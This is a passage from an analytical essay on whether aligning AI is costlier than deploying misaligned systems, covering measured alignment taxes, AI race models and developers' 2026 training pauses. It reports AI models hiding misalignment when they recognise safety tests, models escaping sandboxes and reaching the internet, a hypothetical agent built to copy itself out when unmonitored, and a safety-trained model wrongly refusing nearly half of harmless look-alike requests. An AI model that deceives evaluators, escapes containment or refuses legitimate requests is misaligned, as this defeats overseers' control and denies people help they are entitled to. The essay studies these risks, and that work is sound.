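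He also restated the argument as a case for survival, with a 95 percent chance that humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't address his objection, because survival in this version requires only one premise to fail. He suggests writing an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a research community that takes alignment seriously. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would then give a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

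Carlsmith answers that humanity doesn't necessarily need all three, since a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. He also thinks that some arguments do depend on several things happening together. A prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a tiny probability, and calling it a single event would only hide the reason. The right number of steps depends on the argument, and he thinks three is close to the minimum for this one, because people can reasonably have separate doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive, whether alignment is hard and whether failure would destroy humanity's future.

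He accepts that a common cause can link the steps, but thinks a good argument should then state that cause as a separate premise. He also doubts that the routes his premises leave out account for more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith's reply is convincing about the number of steps, but it leaves open whether his later credences are high enough. The objection seems weakest for the difficulty premise. As Carlsmith tells Soares, how easy alignment is in absolute terms seems to have little to do with when advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. Learning that APS systems are possible and that people want them should therefore not change a reader's view of alignment very much, except insofar as that demand makes misaligned systems more attractive.

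The fourth and fifth premises are more vulnerable, since much has already gone wrong in a world where many developers deploy misaligned systems that do a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith told Soares that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise to reflect a closer link between damage on this scale and the loss of human power. If the fourth rose from 65 to 80 percent and the fifth from 40 to 60 percent, the total risk would rise from 5.1 to 9.5 percent. The difficulty premise alone would have to rise from 40 to 74 percent to have the same effect.

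## Measuring what alignment costs in performance and compute

The gaps in these calculations are invented, but researchers have measured a related quantity, which is how much existing language models lose when developers train them to behave better. A team picks a safety target, such as refusing 95 percent of harmful requests, and trains a model until it meets the target. The team then compares that model with one that had the same training except for the safety part. The drop in scores on mathematics, coding or general knowledge is the alignment tax in performance, and the extra chip time is the tax in computing power.

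Few teams follow this procedure exactly. Most train for a fixed number of rounds and report how safe and capable the model is at the end, so a method can seem to need little compute and sacrifice little capability just because it didn't make the model much safer. They also usually compare the model with the version from just before safety training, which may not be a version anyone would sell.

### Early measurements on language models

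In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested one of the easiest interventions available, which was to put a prompt before each request. The 4,600-word prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an AI assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They gave Python programming problems to models of different sizes, with and without the prompt. The smaller models did worse with it, presumably because it confused them, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, did better.

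On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes. But changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt, so a small drop on one benchmark could easily be due to formatting. The experiment supports the claim that mild steering does little harm to large models' performance. Askell and colleagues caution that more intensive methods might still reduce performance substantially or require much more compute.

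Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested a more intensive method, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to learn from, then ranked its outputs to guide reinforcement learning from human feedback. This made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, and Ouyang and colleagues called the drop an example of an alignment tax.

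The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After training on human feedback | With the fix described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
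| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues fixed the drop in scores by continuing to train the model to predict ordinary text, as in pretraining, during reinforcement learning. This doubled the training time for that stage. They also tried a simpler remedy, a heavier penalty on the model for drifting from its starting point, but it never fully restored the scores, and it made the answers worse by the standard of the contractors' rankings.

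How much of the lost performance the fix recovered depends on whether the prompt includes worked examples. Without them, alignment training lowered the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2.

Alignment training added less than 2 percent to the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on the sample answers and 60 for reinforcement learning with the fix, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine performing a quadrillion operations per second does in a day. Leike's rough guess that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3 is several times higher, presumably because it includes the time of researchers and contractors.

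That compute went into training InstructGPT to do what its users ask. In most cases it followed instructions even when the result could be harmful, and when users told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The 2 percent figure therefore doesn't include the compute needed to make the model harmless, or to prevent power-seeking, which InstructGPT was far too weak to attempt.

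### Safety training for reasoning models

Later researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax. They found that training with human feedback reduced models' ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model. The survey's definition of a safety tax includes the claim that safety training "will inevitably" reduce general performance, but whether the reduction is inevitable is a question for experiments.

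Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, have given the most dramatic results. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on the ordinary language model Qwen-32B-instruct, on one of two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions and suitable responses. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain has long chains of thought.

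They then measured accuracy on competition mathematics from AIME 2024, a broader set of mathematics problems, and graduate-level science questions. To measure harm, they gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts and used another model to judge the answers.

| Model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 percent | 16.7 percent |
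| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 percent | 60.4 percent |
| s1.1-32B trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5 percent | 0.8 percent |
| s1.1-32B trained on SafeChain | 56.3 percent | 30.8 percent |

Training on DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The original Qwen model was more accurate than this retrained copy, so a developer who could accept harmful answers to a sixth of such prompts would have done better to keep the original. Training on SafeChain reduced accuracy much less, but it left almost a third of the answers harmful. The two retrained copies ended up at very different levels of safety, so we can't tell from the table which dataset would reach a given level with less loss of accuracy.

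On eight Nvidia H200 chips, the DirectRefusal training run took ten minutes and the SafeChain run took fifteen. The alignment tax was close to zero in compute but very large in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built on Qwen and again found that DirectRefusal lowered accuracy on the science questions by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of one of them, a DeepSeek model, by only 1 point. They suggest this is because another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so the training data already resembled the model's own writing. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of the other model, LIMO32B, by 8 points and slightly raised its rate of harmful answers, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

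### How much of the loss comes from the method

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, followed up on the idea about writing style. They asked the model they were going to train to rewrite the safety data in its own words. If a rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original text. They then trained one copy of the model on the original data and another on the rewritten data, with the same settings.

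The model, s1.1-7B, was a smaller relative of the one Huang and colleagues used. Its average accuracy was 57.8 percent before safety training, and after training on the R1-ACT dataset it was 21.1 percent with the original data and 42.3 percent with the rewritten data. Both trained versions averaged 98.4 percent on three safety tests. This comes close to fixing a safety target and comparing the accuracy lost in reaching it, and it shows that more than half of the 37-point loss came from how the data was written. With DirectRefusal, rewriting reduced the loss from 39 points to 9, but the safety score also fell from 99.5 to 96.3 percent.

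A measured tax therefore applies only to the method tested, and a better method may reach the same scores with a smaller tax. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. They think safety training may mostly activate knowledge the model already has, which would help explain why a small amount of it can be enough.

The same experiment also shows that a model can look almost perfectly safe on some tests and still give many harmful answers on another. The two R1-ACT models that scored 98.4 percent on three safety tests gave harmful answers to 40 percent of the prompts in a fourth, the one that Huang and colleagues had used.

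### A claim to have eliminated the tax

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, published the most recent of these measurements in November 2026, and they say their method effectively eliminates the tax. They define it as the drop in average reasoning score caused by safety training, or zero if the score rises:

T = max(0, J₀ − J)

J₀ is the score before safety training and J is the score afterwards.

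Their method acts on each small step of training. At any point there is one direction in which to change the model's parameters to improve its safety fastest, and another direction for its reasoning. If the two directions conflict, Sun and colleagues remove the part of the safety step that would make reasoning worse. Write s for the safety direction and r for the reasoning direction. When their inner product ⟨s, r⟩ is negative, the corrected safety step is

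s′ = s − (⟨s, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2), then the inner product is −1 and s′ = (0, 2). The step still moves as far in the second direction, where movement improves safety, but no longer moves backwards in the first. Sun and colleagues prove that the total reasoning loss then stays below a limit that is small if the steps are small. The proof covers only the abilities represented in their reasoning data, which are mathematics, coding and answering questions from a mix of other fields.

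They tested the method on three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made from smaller Qwen models.

| Parameters | Safety score before | Safety score after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

These are large gains in safety with almost no change in average general ability, though some individual scores fell. The 7-billion model, for example, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on one of the two coding tests. Sun and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That is a small loss for a model of that size, but one knowledge test is weak evidence that the training left its reasoning intact.

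Performance fell more on harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. Sun and colleagues found that the 7-billion model wrongly refused 4.7 percent of these requests before safety training and 47.7 percent afterwards, or 22.3 percent if the training included extra examples of harmless requests. The safety scores in the table match those of the version trained without the extra examples, so the almost unchanged general score probably belongs to a model that refused nearly half of these requests. None of these refusals count as tax, because T only measures reasoning.

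Requests like these are a small part of what most people ask, so the refusal rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Still, refusing a nurse who asks about lethal doses is a loss for both her and the company that wants her as a customer.

### Training a model on stories about well-behaved AI

Most of the tests described so far measure whether a model refuses requests from people who want to do harm. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to Carlsmith's concern. With help from Claude Opus 4.5, they wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an AI two options. The misaligned option would help with many possible goals, for example by avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving the developers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values.

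Tice and colleagues suspected that models learn how an AI behaves partly from what people write about AI, much of which is about AI going wrong. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on the same 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one model, they added synthetic documents, amounting to about 1 percent, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

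The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9 percent of the time. The documents described situations similar to those in the questions, so the model might only have learned how to answer those questions. But Tice and colleagues also tested the models on 1,503 questions for which they had written no documents, and the rate still fell from 40 to 6 percent. Removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate less, to 31 percent on the first set of questions and 22 percent on the second. After both models had gone through the same standard training in helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option on 34 percent of the first set and the model with the added documents on 9 percent.

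Adding the documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent. Most of the drop came from tests of basic science and everyday physical reasoning, while the model followed instructions as well as before. Adding the documents only near the end of training reduced the drop to 2 points, and the model still behaved almost as well. Each main training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, so 1 percent more text would add roughly 200 hours, not counting the work of generating the documents.

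Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs with different random starting points, so part of the 2 to 4 point drop could be chance. They also point out that earlier researchers had tuned the ordinary training text to raise scores on several of the seven benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower them.

The results are good evidence that developers can change what a small model says an AI would do using few resources, but much weaker evidence about what a capable system would do when it really had the option. Even if a capable system did choose badly in only 6 percent of such situations, it would be far from practical alignment. Over 100 independent situations, the probability of at least one bad choice would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 percent.

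### When good behaviour pays for itself

Alignment might also make a product better, in which case the alignment tax is negative. InstructGPT is a clear example. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should come only from the text provided, such as summaries, 21 percent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 percent of GPT-3's.

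Askell and colleagues had people compare the answers of two models, but they left out models with no prompt. Those models, which had no alignment at all, would probably not have kept to the format of a conversation or stopped at the right point, so they were too poor as products to include.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect a subsidy in a different area. It proposes designing AI systems to obey the rules that would apply to a person doing the same work, so that a system marketing a product would not make fraudulent claims. It argues that this is feasible partly because people generally expect AI systems to comply with the law. A company might well pay more for an AI agent that is unlikely to get it sued. Nobody can yet say how much more, partly because, as the paper notes, existing tests mostly measure how well models perform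 legal tasks and rarely check whether agents obey the law while doing other work.

Customers may also reward the wrong behaviour. Kolt and colleagues note that training on simple stand-ins for good behaviour can produce sycophantic systems, which flatter people instead of helping them.

Alignment work can bring a large subsidy and still leave the gap in Carlsmith's premise, which is between the difficulty of building an aligned system and that of building a misaligned one that is attractive to deploy. Suppose a company spends $40 million making its model follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests, which brings in an extra $100 million in sales. It spends another $10 million making sure the model won't seek power in rare situations that customers never see. After these costs, the aligned model earns the company $50 million more than a raw text predictor would. But a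 rival could spend only the $40 million and win the same customers with a misaligned model that is $10 million cheaper to build.

Evidence that users prefer aligned models therefore shows only that companies will pay for the kinds of alignment that users notice.

### Why a low measured tax is weak evidence of a small gap

Most of these studies measure what is lost by making models refuse requests, which mainly prevents misuse. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a harmful question asks for a Spanish swear word. A model that refuses to answer might still resist being switched off, and one that answers might not seek power. The loss from refusals, like the loss from restrictions on image generators, isn't an alignment tax in Carlsmith's sense.

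Better questions would only partly solve the problem, because a capable system may recognise when it is being tested. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which AI systems recognised safety tests and sometimes concealed their misalignment. This kind of recognition also increased in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer may therefore spend resources on getting good scores without getting an aligned system.

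The measured tax could therefore be too high or too low. Let c be the lowest possible cost of passing a set of tests, m the cost that a study measures, and a the lowest possible cost of an aligned system. No study can find a cost below the minimum, so m ≥ c. An aligned system should pass the tests if they are good, so a ≥ c. But m could still be larger or smaller than a. The work on rewriting safety data shows that m can be far above c, which would make alignment look too costly. If passing the tests is much easier than being aligned, a is far above c, and a low-cost method of passing makes alignment look too easy.

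How much a low measured tax should change a reader's mind depends mainly on how likely that result would be if the gap were large. To use invented numbers, suppose the reader starts with a 40 percent credence that the gap is large. A study like those above has a 90 percent chance of finding a low tax if the gap is small, and a 70 percent chance if it is large, because passing tests may take little performance or compute either way. After such a finding, the credence should fall to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.54), or 34 percent. If a study could measure how systems behave after deployment, the chance of a misleadingly low result might be only 20 percent, and the credence would then fall to 13 percent.

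Even a system that doesn't recognise tests can fail rarely enough to pass them all. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on all 4,174 of Tice and colleagues' questions would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of 0.07 percent. At that rate, a system that met a million such situations a year would fail about 700 times.

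All the models in these experiments are also far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Tice and colleagues say their models could not handle realistic tests with long tasks and tools, so they tested them on choices between two written options instead. None of the experiments measures how much longer a company would have had to wait before releasing the model.

### What a measurement of the gap would need

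To test the premise directly, an experiment would have to compare an aligned agent with an attractive misaligned one that is equally capable and passes the same tests.

The experimenters also need to know which system is aligned without relying on those tests. Hubinger's suggestion of practising on models that researchers have deliberately misaligned could help. Suppose an independent group trains a capable agent to copy itself to an outside computer whenever it finds a password and sees no sign of monitoring. The group gives identical copies to two teams without revealing the flaw. Both teams have to make the agent pass the usual tests and please customers. One team also has to remove any tendency to seek power, using the methods it would use on a real product.

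The independent group then places both agents in situations that trigger the flaw. These have to look like ordinary work, so the group might replay real jobs from past customers with a password left in one of the files. If the second team has removed the flaw and the first hasn't, the extra money and time the second team spent is an estimate of the gap.

The experimenters should record time as well as money, and they should include failed attempts. If each attempt takes three months and half of them succeed, a team that learns of its failures needs six months on average, so reporting only the successful attempts would make alignment look twice as fast as it is. A team that doesn't learn of its failures stops after three months, and half the time it ends up with a dangerous agent.

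The experimenters would need to repeat the exercise with different flaws and teams, since a single pair of results could reflect one lucky guess. Planted flaws might also differ from those that ordinary training produces. A flaw that someone added in an afternoon might be easier to remove than one that developed alongside the system's other abilities, in which case the experiment would underestimate the gap. But a planted flaw might be harder to remove if the group had trained the agent specifically to hide it.

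## Finding out how much delay developers will accept

An experiment like this might show that an aligned agent takes two months longer to build than an attractive misaligned one. Whether two months is dangerous depends on how long the least patient developer able to build such agents would wait, and developers don't publish that. We can learn more from economists and philosophers, who have worked out how long a rational developer would wait in a race, and from developers that stopped part of their work in 2026 for periods measured in weeks.

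### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which most later models cite, describes a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish.

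A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is small, the teams are about equally skilled, and cutting precautions is the main way to win.

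Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins 1/n of the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting another team win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

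se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent, because a team in a larger field is less likely to win and so loses less by being reckless. Halving the enmity removes the risk of disaster for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

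Information makes this race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everybody's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. If all teams know every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

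Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then unlikely to be a weak team that took big risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so it can't be evidence that a gap between safe and unsafe systems exists. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking, so it leaves out developers that deploy a misaligned system because it passed their tests.

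There is some evidence that people behave roughly as such models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Company boards have lawyers, regulators and far more at stake than the participants did, but the result suggests that a developer may accept less delay when it loses its lead.

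### Whether a worse catastrophe makes developers wait

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to how careful a developer is, although a developer would presumably be more careful if failure would kill its own staff and customers along with everyone else.

In his model, two rival powers race to deploy artificial general intelligence. The system is worth V if it is aligned, which has probability π. If it is misaligned, each side suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. Deploying costs I, and the side that comes second gets a share S of the prize. The expected payoffs are

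first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

Suppose that S is 0, I is 1, π is one half and V is 5. If D is 10, going first has an expected payoff of −3.5 and going second has −5. If D is 100, the payoffs are −48.5 and −50. Going first is better by 1.5 either way, so each side deploys even though it expects to lose. Tan calls the range of V where this happens the "suicide region". It grows with D, because the players deploy whenever V is above 2, while the V needed to justify the risk rises from 12 to 102.

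The problem gets worse when a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system is 60 percent likely to be aligned and its rival's only 50 percent, it gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first, so the more it fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys. Tan points out that the heads of several AI companies have justified taking part in the race in roughly this way.

The weak point is what Tan assumes about waiting. In his comparison, a player that holds back sees its rival deploy at once, with the same chance of catastrophe. He defends this on the grounds that the race is already under way. But suppose the rival deploys with probability q if the player waits, and that both get nothing if neither deploys. With S at 0, deploying is then better only if

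πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D

In the example, the left side is 1.5. If D is 10, the player should deploy only if it is more than 70 percent sure that its rival would. If D is 100, it has to be more than 97 percent sure. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, and stops mattering only when the rival is certain to deploy.

Two players who each expect the other to hold back will therefore both hold back, so the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. Tan cites a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also disputes the analogy. Its author, who teaches philosophy, reports that students who grasp the argument for existential risk often ask why people are still building the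 technology. The usual answer is that nations are in an arms race.

If the critics are right, how long a developer will delay depends heavily on what it believes about its rivals. A credible sign that a competitor has stopped might persuade it to wait longer than another warning about the size of the danger would.

Tan proposes sharing the prize and making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. With D at 10 in the example, promising the second side about 45 percent of the prize would be enough to stop either side from deploying too early. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. Tan admits nobody could pay that, although a smaller deposit would still help.

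### Developers that can pause and start again

Tan's game ends when one side deploys, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction g of a company's top speed. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both companies' profits rise when they race side by side.

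Suppose two evenly matched companies' profits would grow by 40 percent a year at full speed, and g is one half. Their profits would then grow by 20 percent a year if they kept level with the safety threshold instead. They are jointly better off keeping level with the threshold if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 20 percent a year.

What each company does on its own depends on where the risk falls relative to two cut-offs. Below the lower one, both companies race. Above the higher one, only slowing down is stable. Between them, either can happen, depending on what the companies expect of each other. Faster safety progress and more patience about future profits both make slowing down easier to sustain.

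Here the size of the danger does deter companies, because one that pauses can watch its rival and speed up again if the rival cheats. This is also a reason to worry about misleading tests, since two companies that would restrain each other if they understood the risk may race if their tests make it look small.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, more information makes restraint harder, but the teams choose once and can't respond to anything. AI companies revise their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is probably closer to their situation, though these companies often keep their best systems private.

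The number of companies still matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. The paper also finds a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

### Putting months on the race

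These models show when a developer would wait but not for how many months. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to work out the number of months in several papers that share one scenario. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. Gan says repeatedly that the numbers are the forecasters' judgements, not his own estimates.

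In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If they race, the period lasts 18 months. If all three are bound by a single rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

He also calculates how much one more month of delay must improve safety for a laboratory to accept it, which is close to a direct measure of the laboratory's patience. The monthly risks of catastrophe add up to 1.39 in the full-speed scenario, and a racing laboratory accepts another month only if it lowers that total by at least 0.083. Without the prize for arriving first, it would require a reduction of only about 0.0075, because it is impatient for future profits and bears only part of the danger it creates.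 Laboratories in this scenario therefore turn down delays that would reduce the total risk by ten times as much as they would otherwise require.

But Gan took the 18-month figure for racing from the scenario rather than deriving it. He then chose the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. His result shows how strong the competition must be if laboratories race that fast. If racing takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes them spend half.

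His comparison between one laboratory slowing down and all of them doing so depends less on the exact numbers. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. He applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. In his model, the accord leaves each company with as much to gain from going faster as it had before.

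Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator could promise if it can delay development only until a rival catches up, which he assumes takes 12 months. The regulator also wants to cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1.6 percent per company per month. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times more dangerous than the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, and each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to it, for a total of 17.2 months.

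The regulator has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay, so the promise can be kept. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, it takes more than 34 months, and no plan can keep both promises. A shorter lead leaves less room for error. With a six-month lead, the regulator has 24 months, so safety research must be at least 72 percent as productive as assumed.

Gan's best plan is to pause capability research at the start, spend everything on safety, and then follow the original development schedule after the delay. Since computing power quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to follow the schedule. The rest can go to safety research. Even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of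 the value of five years of services.

A developer that refuses to wait could still divert computing power to safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that power from customers with taking it from capability research. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, every new capability still arrives on time, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for a reader who starts with a lower estimate. The year of delay reduces the risk much more.

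Which source is cheaper depends on how much of the computing power can serve customers after the race ends and how much goes to research. If research takes more than about 64 percent, slowing research is cheaper. Gan notes that in one leading laboratory's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers.

### Anthropic makes pausing depend on its lead

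Anthropic has written down something like the delay it will accept. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which replaced that version on 24 February, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". According to The Edge Singapore, the main change was that Anthropic would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

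GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and if Anthropic slowed down while others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. This is the reasoning behind Tan's result that confidence in one's own safety work speeds up the race. The argument may be correct, but any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make it.

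The new rule also resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice* that a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. If every developer adopted the rule, at most one would pause, because only one company at a time can have a significant lead over all the others. When the best models are a few weeks apart, perhaps none would. Anthropic's accepted delay can therefore be long when it is well ahead and can fall to nothing when it isn't.

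It is less clear how strong the earlier promise was. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers argued about whether such commitments had ever meant pausing while other developers carried on. One quoted an earlier text in which a company promises to delay "if needed" so that safeguards are ready in time. The reader conceded that this doesn't explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for that case. The same text discussed escape clauses and the worry that voluntary commitments would bind only the responsible companies.

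Promises of computing power have not been reliable either. Gan recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, over four years, to align superintelligence. Tan notes that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

### The pauses of 2026

A pause shows only the minimum delay a developer will accept. If a company stops for eleven days, fixes the problem and carries on, it was willing to wait at least eleven days, but it might have waited a year. To learn the upper limit, we would have to see a company stop waiting and deploy a system it still thought unsafe. The record of 2026 therefore can't show that developers are impatient, although it does show that some will stop.

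OpenAI was the first developer to pause. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, published in TIME on 18 August, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

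Anthropic described a similar step in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This was six months after it made pausing depend on its lead. Its Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch AI's index in June, so the pause fits the new policy and doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it were behind. The two companies paused some of their training in the same month, which limited how far either could fall behind the other.

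OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped reinforcement learning and even internal use of its frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October.

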